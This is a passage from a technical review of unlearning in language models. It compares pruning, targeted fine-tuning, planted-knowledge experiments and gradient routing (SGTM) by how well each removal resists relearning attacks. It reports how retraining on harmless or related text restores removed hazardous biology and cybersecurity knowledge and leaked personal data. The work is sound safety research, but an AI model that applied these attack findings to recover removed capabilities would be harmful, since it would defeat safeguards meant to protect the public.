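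In the larger model, pruning did not consistently resist retraining better than NPO, and where it did, the model lost more general ability. NPO caused more forgetting than selective pruning, did less damage and still had the lower score after the attack. FRP had a lower score than NPO after the attack (0.195 compared with 0.281), but its utility was also much lower (0.555 compared with 0.663). When the attacker had only the retained facts, NPO did slightly better than FRP with the penalty (0.108 compared with 0.127).

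Results on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge show a similar trade-off. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 44.6% to 27.0%, and retraining on harmless text raised it back to 42.4%. FRP lowered it only to 34.4%, and the same retraining raised it to 37.6%. MMLU accuracy after unlearning was 57.4% with RMU and 53.3% with FRP. Retraining reversed almost none of the reduction from selective pruning, but that reduction was only about three points.

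### Fine-tuning only the layers that look facts up

Guo and colleagues combined the two approaches by locating the parts behind a capability and training only those parts. They compared two ways of choosing the parts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Output tracing selects the components that most affect the final answer when altered. The other method selects the layers where the model retrieves the relevant fact.

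Guo and colleagues located the retrieval layers for athletes by training simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply between about the second and the eighth layer, so they selected the feed-forward parts of those layers. Output tracing more often identified later parts, which turn a retrieved fact into an answer. They expected that changing only these later parts would leave the fact available through any other route to the output.

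One experiment made the models forget which athletes play basketball. The table gives accuracy in percent. Causal tracing and attribution patching are the two forms of output tracing. The multiple-choice questions listed four sports, so guessing would score 25%.

| Part trained | Original wording | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
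| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Training the components selected by attribution patching removed the answer completely in the original wording but left most of it available in another format. Training the fact-lookup layers removed it in both, as did training the whole model, which scored 1.8 points lower on MMLU. Localization by output tracing was therefore worse than no localization, and localizing to the fact-lookup layers mainly reduced the side effects.

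To test relearning, Guo and colleagues trained the models to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes, retrained them on the true sport for half of those athletes, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the other half reached up to 63% when the false answers had been trained into parts chosen by output tracing, and about 20% when they had been trained into the fact-lookup layers. But models trained as a whole, or in randomly chosen parts, resisted relearning nearly as well as those trained in the fact-lookup layers. Guessing among the three sports would score about 33%, so a score of 20% partly reflects how firmly the model had learned the false answer.

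The classifiers show more directly what remained. After edits guided by output tracing, they could still identify the true sport almost perfectly from some early layers. After edits to the fact-lookup layers, they identified the true sport least often and the false one earliest. But in Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or all its feed-forward layers gave similar results.

Guo and colleagues also tried deletion at the same locations, training a mask that set some weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. When equal numbers of weights were deleted, only the masks in the fact-lookup layers made the models forget basketball players in multiple-choice questions too. The choice of layers mattered for deletion much as it did for fine-tuning.

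### What makes a removal last

Deletion itself does not seem to make a removal last, because the two pruning methods in *Distance Is Not Enough* differ in resistance even when they change the weights by about the same amount. In one matched pair, selective pruning moved the weights of Llama-3.2-1B by a distance of 86 and FRP by 89. Under the combined attack, extraction strength rose by 0.173 after selective pruning and by 0.079 after FRP. The fine-tuning results of Xiao and colleagues also support this conclusion, since CIR made a large difference without deleting anything.

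Distance also explains little of the recovery. Across 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with the amount of recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that the models that had moved furthest always recovered least. Leaving out the FRP models weakened the correlation to −0.10. Siddiqui and colleagues had also measured whether the loss rises on a straight line between the old and new weights. This measure was zero on TOFU for all 42 models made by fine-tuning or FRP, so it could not rank them.

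Weights can move far from their original values without the model losing a capability. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports adding random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B, moving them nearly as far as FRP had. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and retraining on harmless text lowered it further. The noisy model had forgotten almost nothing that an attack could restore, so it looks very robust if judged only by the change in accuracy during retraining.

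A better predictor was the forget-retain alignment gap, which measures whether an edit changed the weights that matter for the forget set. With D for the squared change in each weight, it is

gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is the cosine similarity over all the weights. Its correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without the FRP models. The gap is tiny for every fine-tuning method and much larger for pruning, so part of this correlation may simply reflect the difference between those two groups. It can't explain why some fine-tuning methods resist so much better than others.

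The best-supported explanation for whether retraining brings a capability back is which representations the edit changed, because this explanation covers both deletion and fine-tuning and has been tested with experimental controls. It comes in two versions: Xiao and colleagues avoid directions that vary strongly on the forget set, while FRP avoids weights that ordinary text uses. Sondej and colleagues treat these as largely the same, arguing that strong forget-set directions carry general content such as common English words.

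Their evidence for that is mixed. The 50 strongest directions accounted for 36% of the variation on retained text in Llama, so they are certainly shared. But Sondej and colleagues also report that the ratio of forget-set to retain-set variation was about 4 for the strongest directions and 1.3 for the weakest. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that the strongest directions are more specific to the forget set than the weakest. In later experiments, RepSelect worked better when it used the retain set to find the directions to avoid, combined with a change in the scaling. This result favours avoiding the directions that ordinary text uses.

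This account can explain why some deletions succeed without assuming that deletion has a special advantage. Deleting a weight or subcomponent that only the target uses is a selective edit, and so is a careful gradient step. The account also suggests why harmful answers returned after so few examples. The weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted served many kinds of harmful request, and a mechanism shared that widely is easy to rebuild from a few of them.

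The best deletion methods have not yet been fairly compared with the best fine-tuning methods. *Distance Is Not Enough* tests pruning against gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, while Xiao and colleagues and Sondej and colleagues mainly compare their methods with other forms of fine-tuning. The most detailed results in *Distance Is Not Enough* also concern invented facts that the models had recently learned by fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues avoid such benchmarks because tests on inserted knowledge may overestimate robustness. Vigouroux and Sharkey's deletions of subcomponents, the most precise in the literature on decomposition, have not yet been tested with retraining.

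To compare RepSelect, FRP and component deletion, experimenters could use each to remove knowledge that the same model acquired in pretraining, stopping each at the same KL divergence on ordinary text. They would then retrain each resulting model on half of the questions about that knowledge, at several learning rates, until recovery levelled off, and test it on the other half.

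## Experiments with knowledge planted in known weights

The forget-retain alignment gap measures whether an edit changed the weights that matter for the forget set, but it only estimates which weights those are, because nobody knows which weights hold a fact in an ordinary model. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is circular to check an unlearning method by comparing the weights it changes with those a localization method picks out. If both methods favour neurons with large activations, they will agree even when the fact is stored elsewhere. Deleting the chosen weights is a better check, but it can miss other weights that also matter. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, needed two separate sets of weights for code.

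Some experiments choose where knowledge will be stored before the model learns it. In 2024, Chang, Thomason and Jia fine-tuned only chosen neurons on certain texts, then tested whether localization methods could find those neurons. They also tried deletion on texts that models had memorized during ordinary training. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), removing the located neurons often affected other memorized texts too. Boglioni and colleagues plant knowledge in individual weights instead of whole neurons to test unlearning methods.

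### Personal data in 5% of the weights

Boglioni and colleagues started from two open models, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo-3 with 7 billion, and continued their pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data about 1,200 invented people. The personal data came in encyclopedia-style articles, forum posts, reviews and question-and-answer pairs. They divided the invented people into six groups and gave each group a mask, which is a random 5% of the individual weights in the attention and feed-forward parts of all but the last two layers, with no weight in more than one mask.

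When the model trains on text about one of these people, the training code sets the gradient to zero outside the mask for that person's group, so only the masked weights change. On ordinary text, all the weights change, including those in the masks. Masks of 1% or 2% of the weights were too small for either model to memorize enough of the data. Since 2% of the larger model is more weights than 5% of the smaller one, the share of the weights seems to matter more than their number.

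Three of the groups supply the forget set and the other three supply the retain set. Email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers are tested separately. Each test uses 100 people whose details should be forgotten and 100 whose details should be kept. The model could reproduce all of their details beforehand. The two sets always contain different kinds of data, such as email addresses to forget and license numbers to keep, because some methods did poorly when both sets contained the same kind.

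### Measuring localization precision

An unlearning method that targets the right weights should change the masked weights of the forget set more than the others. Boglioni and colleagues give each weight a score, such as the size of its change during unlearning, and compute

AUC = the probability that a random weight inside the mask scores higher than a random weight outside it

with ties counting half. If two masked weights change by 3 and 1 and two others by 2 and 0, the masked weight has the larger change in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that ignores the mask scores about 0.5. The researchers also tried other scores, such as how far the change reversed the one made in planting, and reported the highest AUC they found for each method.

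The experiments tested three existing methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no reference copy of the original model and adjusts for answer length. AlphaEdit calculates changes to the output matrices of a few feed-forward layers. MemFlex finds the parts of the model where the gradients from the forget set and the retain set point in different directions, and trains only those parts. A fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the mask and trains with gradient difference, changing only the weights where the forget set was planted.

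The table gives the results for email addresses. Recall is the percentage of answer tokens that the model gets right, and the MMLU column gives the change in percentage points.

| Model and method | Recall, forget set | Recall, retain set | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
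| 1B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

MemFlex and SimNPO could make a model stop reciting the data without targeting the weights that held it, but the table overstates how well both methods worked. In the larger model, MemFlex kept the correct tokens of the retained answers ranked highest but reduced the probability of those answers from near certainty to almost zero, while OracleGrad kept it at 99.9%. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data.

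OracleGrad's high AUC follows from its design, since it can't change anything outside the mask. The scores of 0.5 are also limited evidence about the other methods. The masks are made of randomly chosen single weights, so a method that edits whole neurons, heads or read-and-write pairs can't match them. Deleting subcomponents would presumably score about 0.5 too. In early tests, Boglioni and colleagues also planted data in whole neurons and attention heads, which memorized it about equally well. Those masks would be a fairer test of methods that edit more than single weights.

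### Recovery after an attack

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the forgotten data would resurface by fine-tuning each unlearned model on the details of other invented people, whom the model had memorized but who were in neither set. They then prompted the model 200 times for each of the 100 forgotten people and counted a leak if the right answer appeared at least once. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the fine-tuning data did not include the forgotten details.

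AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses. For AlphaEdit, little of this was recovery, because the model had not forgotten most of the addresses before the attack. SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise targeting leads to real erasure. But for phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, despite its AUC of about 0.5. For license numbers in one comparison, the two methods leaked the details of exactly the same people, which suggests that some data are hard to remove by any method.

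Email addresses are also the easiest of these data to guess, since they often contain the person's name, and with 200 attempts some guesses could be right by chance. Running the attack on a model that had never seen the forgotten people would show how many of the leaks were guesses. The attack was also mild, because it used the same method as the earlier instruction tuning, which trains small LoRA additions to the last two layers, where no personal data had been planted. A stronger attacker would retrain the whole model.

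A more basic problem is that OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in both its loss and the weights it may change, so either could explain its better results. Changing fewer weights could also explain them, regardless of which weights they are. *LACUNA* does not include a matched control that trains with OracleGrad's loss on an equally large set of wrong weights.

### Zeroing or resetting the planted weights

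OracleGrad is a form of fine-tuning. Its success supports the view that editing the right weights helps, but doesn't show that deleting them would work. Boglioni and colleagues did not try setting the weights holding the planted knowledge to zero or restoring their earlier values.

Zeroing the masked weights would be a poor choice here because they also hold what the model learned before the planting. The three masks of the forget set together cover about 15% of the weights in their layers, so zeroing them would probably ruin the model. Resetting each weight to its value before the planting would be better, but it would still have side effects, because the masked weights have also been trained on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text since then, and the rest of the model has adapted to these weights.

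Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, measured this kind of adaptation in a model trained on simple children's stories. They reserved some feed-forward neurons for stories that appeared many times in the training data, and masked the gradients so that these stories changed only the reserved neurons and other stories changed only the rest. Removing the reserved neurons made the model worse at predicting new stories, so deletion can do harm even when the location of the deleted knowledge is known exactly. The damage grew as training went on. All the neurons had been active on every text, so the general neurons had learned to work alongside the reserved ones, even though no story changed both groups.

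*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for knowledge that nobody planted. The researchers looked for neurons whose outgoing weights promote words about a single concept, and found hundreds of such concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these weights and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running, whereas directly ablating them removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. The benchmark covers only concepts for which the researchers found such a neuron, so these are probably among the easiest to delete.

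### The right weights against the wrong ones

The matched control missing from *LACUNA* is at the centre of an earlier experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They used the invented authors of TOFU and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the retain set.
2. They chose a random 10% of the feed-forward neurons and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons on the forget set.
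3. They unlearned the forget set by training either the same outgoing weights or those of a different random 10%.

Each unlearning run produces a model that has forgotten nearly everything. Lee and colleagues mixed its weights with those from before unlearning, in different proportions, to get models that had forgotten to different degrees. They plotted how much each model retained against how much it had forgotten, using extraction strength for both, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. The table gives averages over five random choices of neurons. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that puts more weight on tokens the model is confident about.

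| Method | Llama, planted weights | Llama, other weights | OLMo, planted weights | OLMo, other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Training the weights that held the knowledge gave the better result in four of the eight comparisons, as expected by chance, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Five runs each may have been too few to detect a small advantage, but the choice of method clearly mattered far more than the choice of weights. Results were similar for the quality of forgetting once the model had lost 5% of its utility, and in a test with invented phone numbers and email addresses.

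Lee and colleagues had first compared three existing localization methods, including MemFlex, with a random choice of neurons. Under NPO, the random choice did at least as well in both models. Taken alone, this result could mean that the methods had picked the wrong neurons. But even a perfect choice did not help in the planting experiment, which makes that explanation less important.

This is surprising because the ideal edit in this design is known and changes only the planted weights. Resetting them to their values after step 1 would exactly restore the model that had never seen the forget set. Gradient-based unlearning did not recover those values, even when it could change only the planted weights. Its loss is designed to change the model's answers, and many settings of the weights produce the same answers.

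Lee and colleagues therefore used a more direct target, training the weights to make each feed-forward layer's output match its output in the model from step 1. Changing the other neurons achieved this about as well as changing the ones where the knowledge had been planted.

### How one set of weights can hide another

A small example shows how an edit to the wrong weights can work, and what it might leave behind. Take a layer with two neurons, whose output is

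a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations and v₁ and v₂ the outgoing weights. Planting a fact adds d to v₁. On a question about the fact, a₁ is 2 and a₂ is 1, so the planted knowledge adds 2d to the output. Subtracting d from v₁ removes it. Subtracting 2d from v₂ gives the same output on this question, but leaves the planted change in v₁.

The two edits have different effects on other inputs. After the edit to v₂, a reworded question that activates only the first neuron brings the fact back, and an ordinary text that activates only the second, with a₂ = 1, produces an output that is wrong by 2d. An attacker who retrains the model on that ordinary text will restore v₂, and the original question will then produce the planted answer again. The same retraining would not recover the answer after the edit to v₁, because that edit leaves v₂ unchanged.

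This would explain how both studies could be right. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention immediately after unlearning, when the two edits can look alike, and did not attack their models. Boglioni and colleagues also found that SimNPO could suppress most of the planted data without targeting it, and that OracleGrad's advantage in resistance appeared only after the attack. Guo and colleagues likewise report that some localized edits made unlearning more robust. But the explanation is still a guess. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, editing the wrong weights did no more harm to the retain set than editing the right ones, so retraining on retained text might have had little to correct.

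Another difference between the studies favours OracleGrad. In *LACUNA*, the retained people's details are in separate masks, which OracleGrad can't change. Lee and colleagues taught their models the retain set using all the weights, including those that later received the forget set. In their models, even an edit confined to the right weights could therefore damage retained knowledge, as it could in an ordinary model.

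An experiment on the models that Boglioni and colleagues have released could answer both questions. Three copies would be trained with gradient difference until they had forgotten equally, with updates limited to the correct masks in the first, limited to wrong masks of the same size in the second, and applied to the whole model in the third. A fourth copy would have its planted weights reset instead. Retraining all four on the details of other people would show whether choosing the right location makes forgetting last, and whether resetting has any advantage over further training.

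### Circuits that move during training

Even a correct map of a model may become outdated when the model is fine-tuned. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked how circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B changed during fine-tuning. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's parts that matter most for a task. For each connection, they measured how much the output changed when they replaced the signal passing through it, then added up the sizes of the changes in these effects since fine-tuning began. If one connection's effect falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the total is 0.6, before an adjustment for the scale of each task.

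The circuits moved even for examples that the model had answered correctly before training, and they moved more for skills than for knowledge. One of the two skills tested was induction, or continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, such as completing a surname that has already appeared. The connections of the attention parts shifted by 1.65 and 1.54 (in units of 0.00001) for the skills, compared with 1.15 and 1.20 for two sets of factual questions. The feed-forward parts shifted less in every case, by 0.84 and 0.74 for the skills and 0.46 and 0.41 for the facts.

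Chen and colleagues argue that localization helps with unlearning only when the circuit stays roughly where it was. They tested this by unlearning one kind of knowledge, hazardous biology, and one skill, induction. They trained the whole model, only the parts in the circuit, or an equal number of random parts. In the table, forgetting is 100 minus the accuracy on the target, and retention is the accuracy on elementary science questions.

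| Target | Parts trained | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5 | 46.7 |
| Biology | Random | 71.6 | 44.1 |
| Biology | Circuit | 73.6 | 45.7 |
| Induction | All | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Induction | Random | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Induction | Circuit | 95.5 | 36.7 |

Choosing the circuit over random parts improved forgetting by 2.0 points for biology and by 0.3 for induction. These differences fit the paper's argument but are small. Biology questions have four options, so guessing gives a forgetting score of 75, and all three versions were close to that limit. Induction also had little room to improve. Most of the benefit for induction came from training fewer parts, regardless of which ones.

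The results of Lee and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the idea that localization works for knowledge. They planted facts in feed-forward weights, which should be the most favourable case for localization, but choosing the right location still made no difference. Their test of location was stricter than that of Chen and colleagues, who selected whole matrices by their effect on the output, because it compared equally sized sets of neurons within the same kind of layer.

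A circuit that moves during training should matter less for deletion than for fine-tuning. Deletion is a single edit, so the circuit only has to be located in the current model. Fine-tuning restricted to a circuit keeps training the same parts as the model changes, and may freeze others that have become important. Chen and colleagues found that on arithmetic, where the original circuit was no better than a random choice, a circuit taken from an already fine-tuned model gave better results. The risk for deletion is that later training rebuilds the capability elsewhere. Mild changes need not cause this, since the code regions that Kum and colleagues deleted were still important after compression and light fine-tuning.

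### How far planted knowledge resembles natural knowledge

Researchers who plant knowledge in chosen weights know where it is stored, but the model holds it in an unusual way. In *LACUNA*, texts and questions about the invented people make up 3.4 billion of the 7.7 billion training tokens, or nearly 3 million tokens per person. Few private individuals appear nearly as often in real training data. Even with this much repetition, the models memorized less than they did when the same training could change all the weights. Ordinary training would therefore probably not confine a person's details to a random twentieth of a model's weights.

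Studies of natural memorization support the same conclusion. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found that memorized paragraphs involved many layers and components, but their gradients in the lower layers were larger than those for other text, and one attention head in a low layer seemed especially involved. Fine-tuning only the weights with large gradients was enough to make the model unlearn the paragraphs. Natural memories may therefore be more spread out than planted ones but easier to find, because their location depends on how the model works rather than on a random draw.

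How well removal works also depends on the content. Besides planting knowledge, Ghosal and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way on 100 passages repeated 128 times, which were either normal stories or stories with strings of random tokens attached. They then located and removed the neurons responsible. With the better of two localization methods, this erased the random strings with little damage to the model, but it was less effective on the normal stories and did more damage. A story shares its grammar and vocabulary with the rest of the training text, so the model can memorize it partly with neurons that also process other text. Phone and license numbers are closer to random strings, so results for them may overstate how easy it would be to remove a body of knowledge such as virology.

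The point in training at which a model learned something may also matter. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) found that models respond differently to unlearning facts from pretraining than to unlearning facts added by fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues planted their facts at the end of training, when nothing else in the model depended on them. Boglioni and colleagues mixed theirs with ordinary text, which is more realistic, but they still began with a model that had finished most of its training. Knowledge acquired early has had far longer to become part of other abilities.

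These differences weaken any claim that a method that works on planted data will also work on natural knowledge. They weaken the negative result of Lee and colleagues less. If knowing the exact location of planted knowledge doesn't help gradient-based unlearning, knowing an approximate location in an ordinary model is unlikely to help much, at least before an attack. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that finding knowledge after training may not always be realistic. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorizes to chosen weights or modules from the start.

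## Models trained so that a capability can be cut out

A developer can confine whole subjects and skills to chosen weights, much as Boglioni and colleagues suggest for sensitive data. The developer reserves part of the network before training, steers the capability into that part during training, and deletes it at the end, so nobody has to search the finished model for the neurons responsible.

### Gradient routing

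*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the training method behind most of this work. In ordinary training, the gradient from every text flows back through the whole network. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text or on the individual token. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient pass, 0 blocks it, and values in between weaken it. The model still uses all its parts to make a prediction, so the masks only change which weights learn from which data.

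For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues added new neurons to some layers of a 28-million-parameter model and trained it from scratch on children's stories. The forget set was every story with a word such as "tree" or "forest", about a fifth of the data. On selected tokens in these stories, they reduced or even reversed the training updates to the original neurons in those layers, so the new neurons did much of the learning. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the model on the retain set to repair the damage.

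When they labelled every forget story, deletion had no clear advantage. They retrained each model on 64 forget stories, which undid most of RMU's effect. After a correction for the general damage that deletion caused, deletion resisted this retraining only about as well as RMU did. A model trained without the forget stories resisted best. When they labelled only some of the forget stories and treated the rest as ordinary text, deletion raised the forget loss more than any other method, including filtering the labelled stories out of the training data. But the more stories they routed, the worse the model did on the retain set.

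A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters is harder to interpret. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion alone was not selective. They then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and retrained it on two of the biology papers. Afterwards, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. Part of this gap may arise because the 32 steps used only general text, and deleting 80 random neurons per layer might also produce some of it.

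### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they proceeded as follows:

1. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology.
2. On articles labelled as biology, they ran the whole model but set the gradient to zero for all the other weights, so only the reserved subnetwork learned.
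3. On a random 10% of the other articles, they switched the subnetwork off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it.
4. On the remaining articles, which they treated as unlabelled, they trained the whole model in the ordinary way.
5. After training, they set the subnetwork's weights to zero.

The earlier method blocked gradients at the neurons' activations. This disturbed learning in earlier layers, because gradients could no longer reach them through those neurons, and it still let labelled text change the neurons' outgoing weights. SGTM computes the full gradient first and discards the unwanted part just before the weights are updated. The earlier method also used compute inefficiently. On the Wikipedia task, its final losses were about the same as those a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through training.

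### Absorption

In step 4, biology in unlabelled articles can change every weight, but Cloud and colleagues found that much of the capability still collects in the reserved part. They called this effect absorption. Their explanation is that once the reserved neurons have learned from labelled text, they also help to predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other neurons to correct.

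A model with two weights illustrates this. Let r be an ordinary weight and f a reserved one, and suppose the model outputs r + f when the correct output is 1. With the loss ½(r + f − 1)², both weights have the same gradient, so training changes them by equal amounts. If both start at 0, training on unlabelled text raises each to 0.5, and deleting f leaves half of the correct output. If labelled text has already raised f to 0.9, training on unlabelled text raises r only to 0.05 and f to 0.95, and deleting f leaves only a twentieth of the correct output.

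Absorption happens only if the reserved part is running when the model reads the unlabelled text. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, an older design called DEMix, which runs only one subject's module at a time, showed no absorption. Absorption can extend to related content. When they routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's activations, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became closely aligned with that position.

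Shilov and colleagues measured how much escapes absorption. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They defined

leakage = S / U

where U is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data, and S is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same Spanish loss. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, U was 144 million and S was 965,000, so the leakage was 0.7%. It stayed at or below about 2% with up to 40% unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, over a range from 8 to 64 million parameters. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every text that the filter misses.

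With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish about as well as SGTM and did less harm to English. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM removed more Spanish at any given level of English performance, but the filtered model reached SGTM's final English loss 80% of the way through training.

The experiment probably overstates how well absorption handles real labelling errors, because the Spanish text left unlabelled was chosen at random, whereas a classifier tends to miss texts that differ from the ones it catches, and because Spanish shares few words with English. The evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. When Shilov and colleagues turned the masks off and measured the gradients, Spanish text gave the reserved weights much larger updates than English text did, but both languages gave the other weights updates of similar size. They suggest that the direction of those updates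 matters more than their size.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

The biology experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, 3.7% of which were in articles an automatic classifier labelled as biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

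Deletion can push the probabilities of some biology words so low that the loss exaggerates how much knowledge is gone. To prevent this, the researchers fitted a correction for each vocabulary token in every model before measuring the loss. They also converted losses into training compute. In the table, 5% means an ordinary model trained on all the data would need 5% of its full training compute to predict that kind of text equally well.

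| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM after deletion | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general topics because they trained for the same number of steps, with more of them spent on those topics. SGTM removed more biology than either filter. One likely reason is that articles on medicine and the environment also contain biology, which SGTM can absorb but the weak filter leaves in the training data. SGTM also damaged those subjects much more than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues argue for SGTM by comparing models at equal retain loss, where SGTM had the higher biology loss throughout. An experiment with military history as the target gave similar results.

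### Relearning biology after SGTM and after RMU

To test how durable the removal was, Shilov and colleagues retrained all the weights of each model on equal parts biology and other text. They counted the steps until the model predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model trained on everything.

| Model | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
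| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The retraining text taught biology directly, so some recovery was new learning. The SGTM model needed about as much retraining as the filtered models, which had never trained on the labelled biology articles, so it can have retained little usable knowledge. The original training data contained only about 137 million biology tokens, and the SGTM model needed two thirds as many to catch up. RMU, in contrast, left most of the knowledge in place.

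Shilov and colleagues' comparison of SGTM with RMU is one of the few direct comparisons between deleting a subnetwork and unlearning by fine-tuning, but the two models differed in more than the method of removal. RMU was applied to an ordinary model that had already learned biology with all its weights, and it changed the feed-forward weights of three layers for 250 steps of four texts each. SGTM had controlled where its model could store biology knowledge throughout training.

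The SGTM model had also learned little biology before deletion. It predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, and deletion lowered this to 1%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the training. The filtered models support this, since they were just as hard to retrain even though nothing was deleted from them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly found that, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out single tokens was ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

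The relearning test used the stricter version of SGTM, but a looser version would have tested deletion better because deletion removed most of what it knew about biology. The looser version had a larger subnetwork and let biology text update the embeddings and the output weights of the feed-forward layers. By the compute measure, it scored 70% on biology before deletion and 12% after.

Shilov and colleagues did rule out the explanation that SGTM relearned biology slowly only because it was a worse model overall. SGTM was slightly worse than the filtered models on general topics, so they repeated the test with filtered models from an earlier point in training, when those models' general loss equalled SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to recover as the weak filter did. Its biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial.

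### Fine-tuning a model that is easy to separate

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to make their six models with different degrees of entanglement, then unlearned biology by fine-tuning instead of deleting the biology subnetwork. This choice affects what their result implies about deletion.

Each model had ordinary training followed by SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. Spreading SGTM steps throughout the run would not have produced such a gradual range of separation, because absorption would have separated biology substantially even when SGTM steps were rare.

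To check whether SGTM separated biology from other subjects, the researchers took 1,024 texts per subject area and averaged the last layer's activations over each text, which gave one point per text. On all three measures of distance between the groups of points, biology moved further from other subjects as the share of SGTM steps grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Two groups of non-biology subjects, which SGTM was not set up to separate, also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

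The fine-tuning methods received no information about how the models had been trained. Separation cut the damage to retained text to about a quarter under two of them, WGA (the weighted form of gradient ascent) and RMU. RMU did very little damage to retained text in any of the models, so the absolute reduction was small. Separation helped only slightly, if at all, under the third method, which trains on the retain set while moving the weights away from their original values.

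Wybitul and colleagues also measured the damage to the models' performance in medicine, chemistry and environmental topics, which none of the methods had protected. Under WGA, the most entangled model again lost about four times as much as the best-separated ones. The models ranked in the same order under the third method, though with overlapping errors, and in no clear order under RMU.

Separating a capability during training can thus make fine-tuning more precise, even if nobody deletes the reserved part. When deleting that part does little other damage, the model's structure may contribute more to the result than the use of deletion does. However, the best-separated models had probably learned less biology, as Shilov and colleagues' model had, so raising their biology loss by 0.4 may not remove the same knowledge as it does in an ordinary model. The experiment also measured only precision,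 not whether the effects of fine-tuning last longer in a separable model.

### Removable modules in larger models

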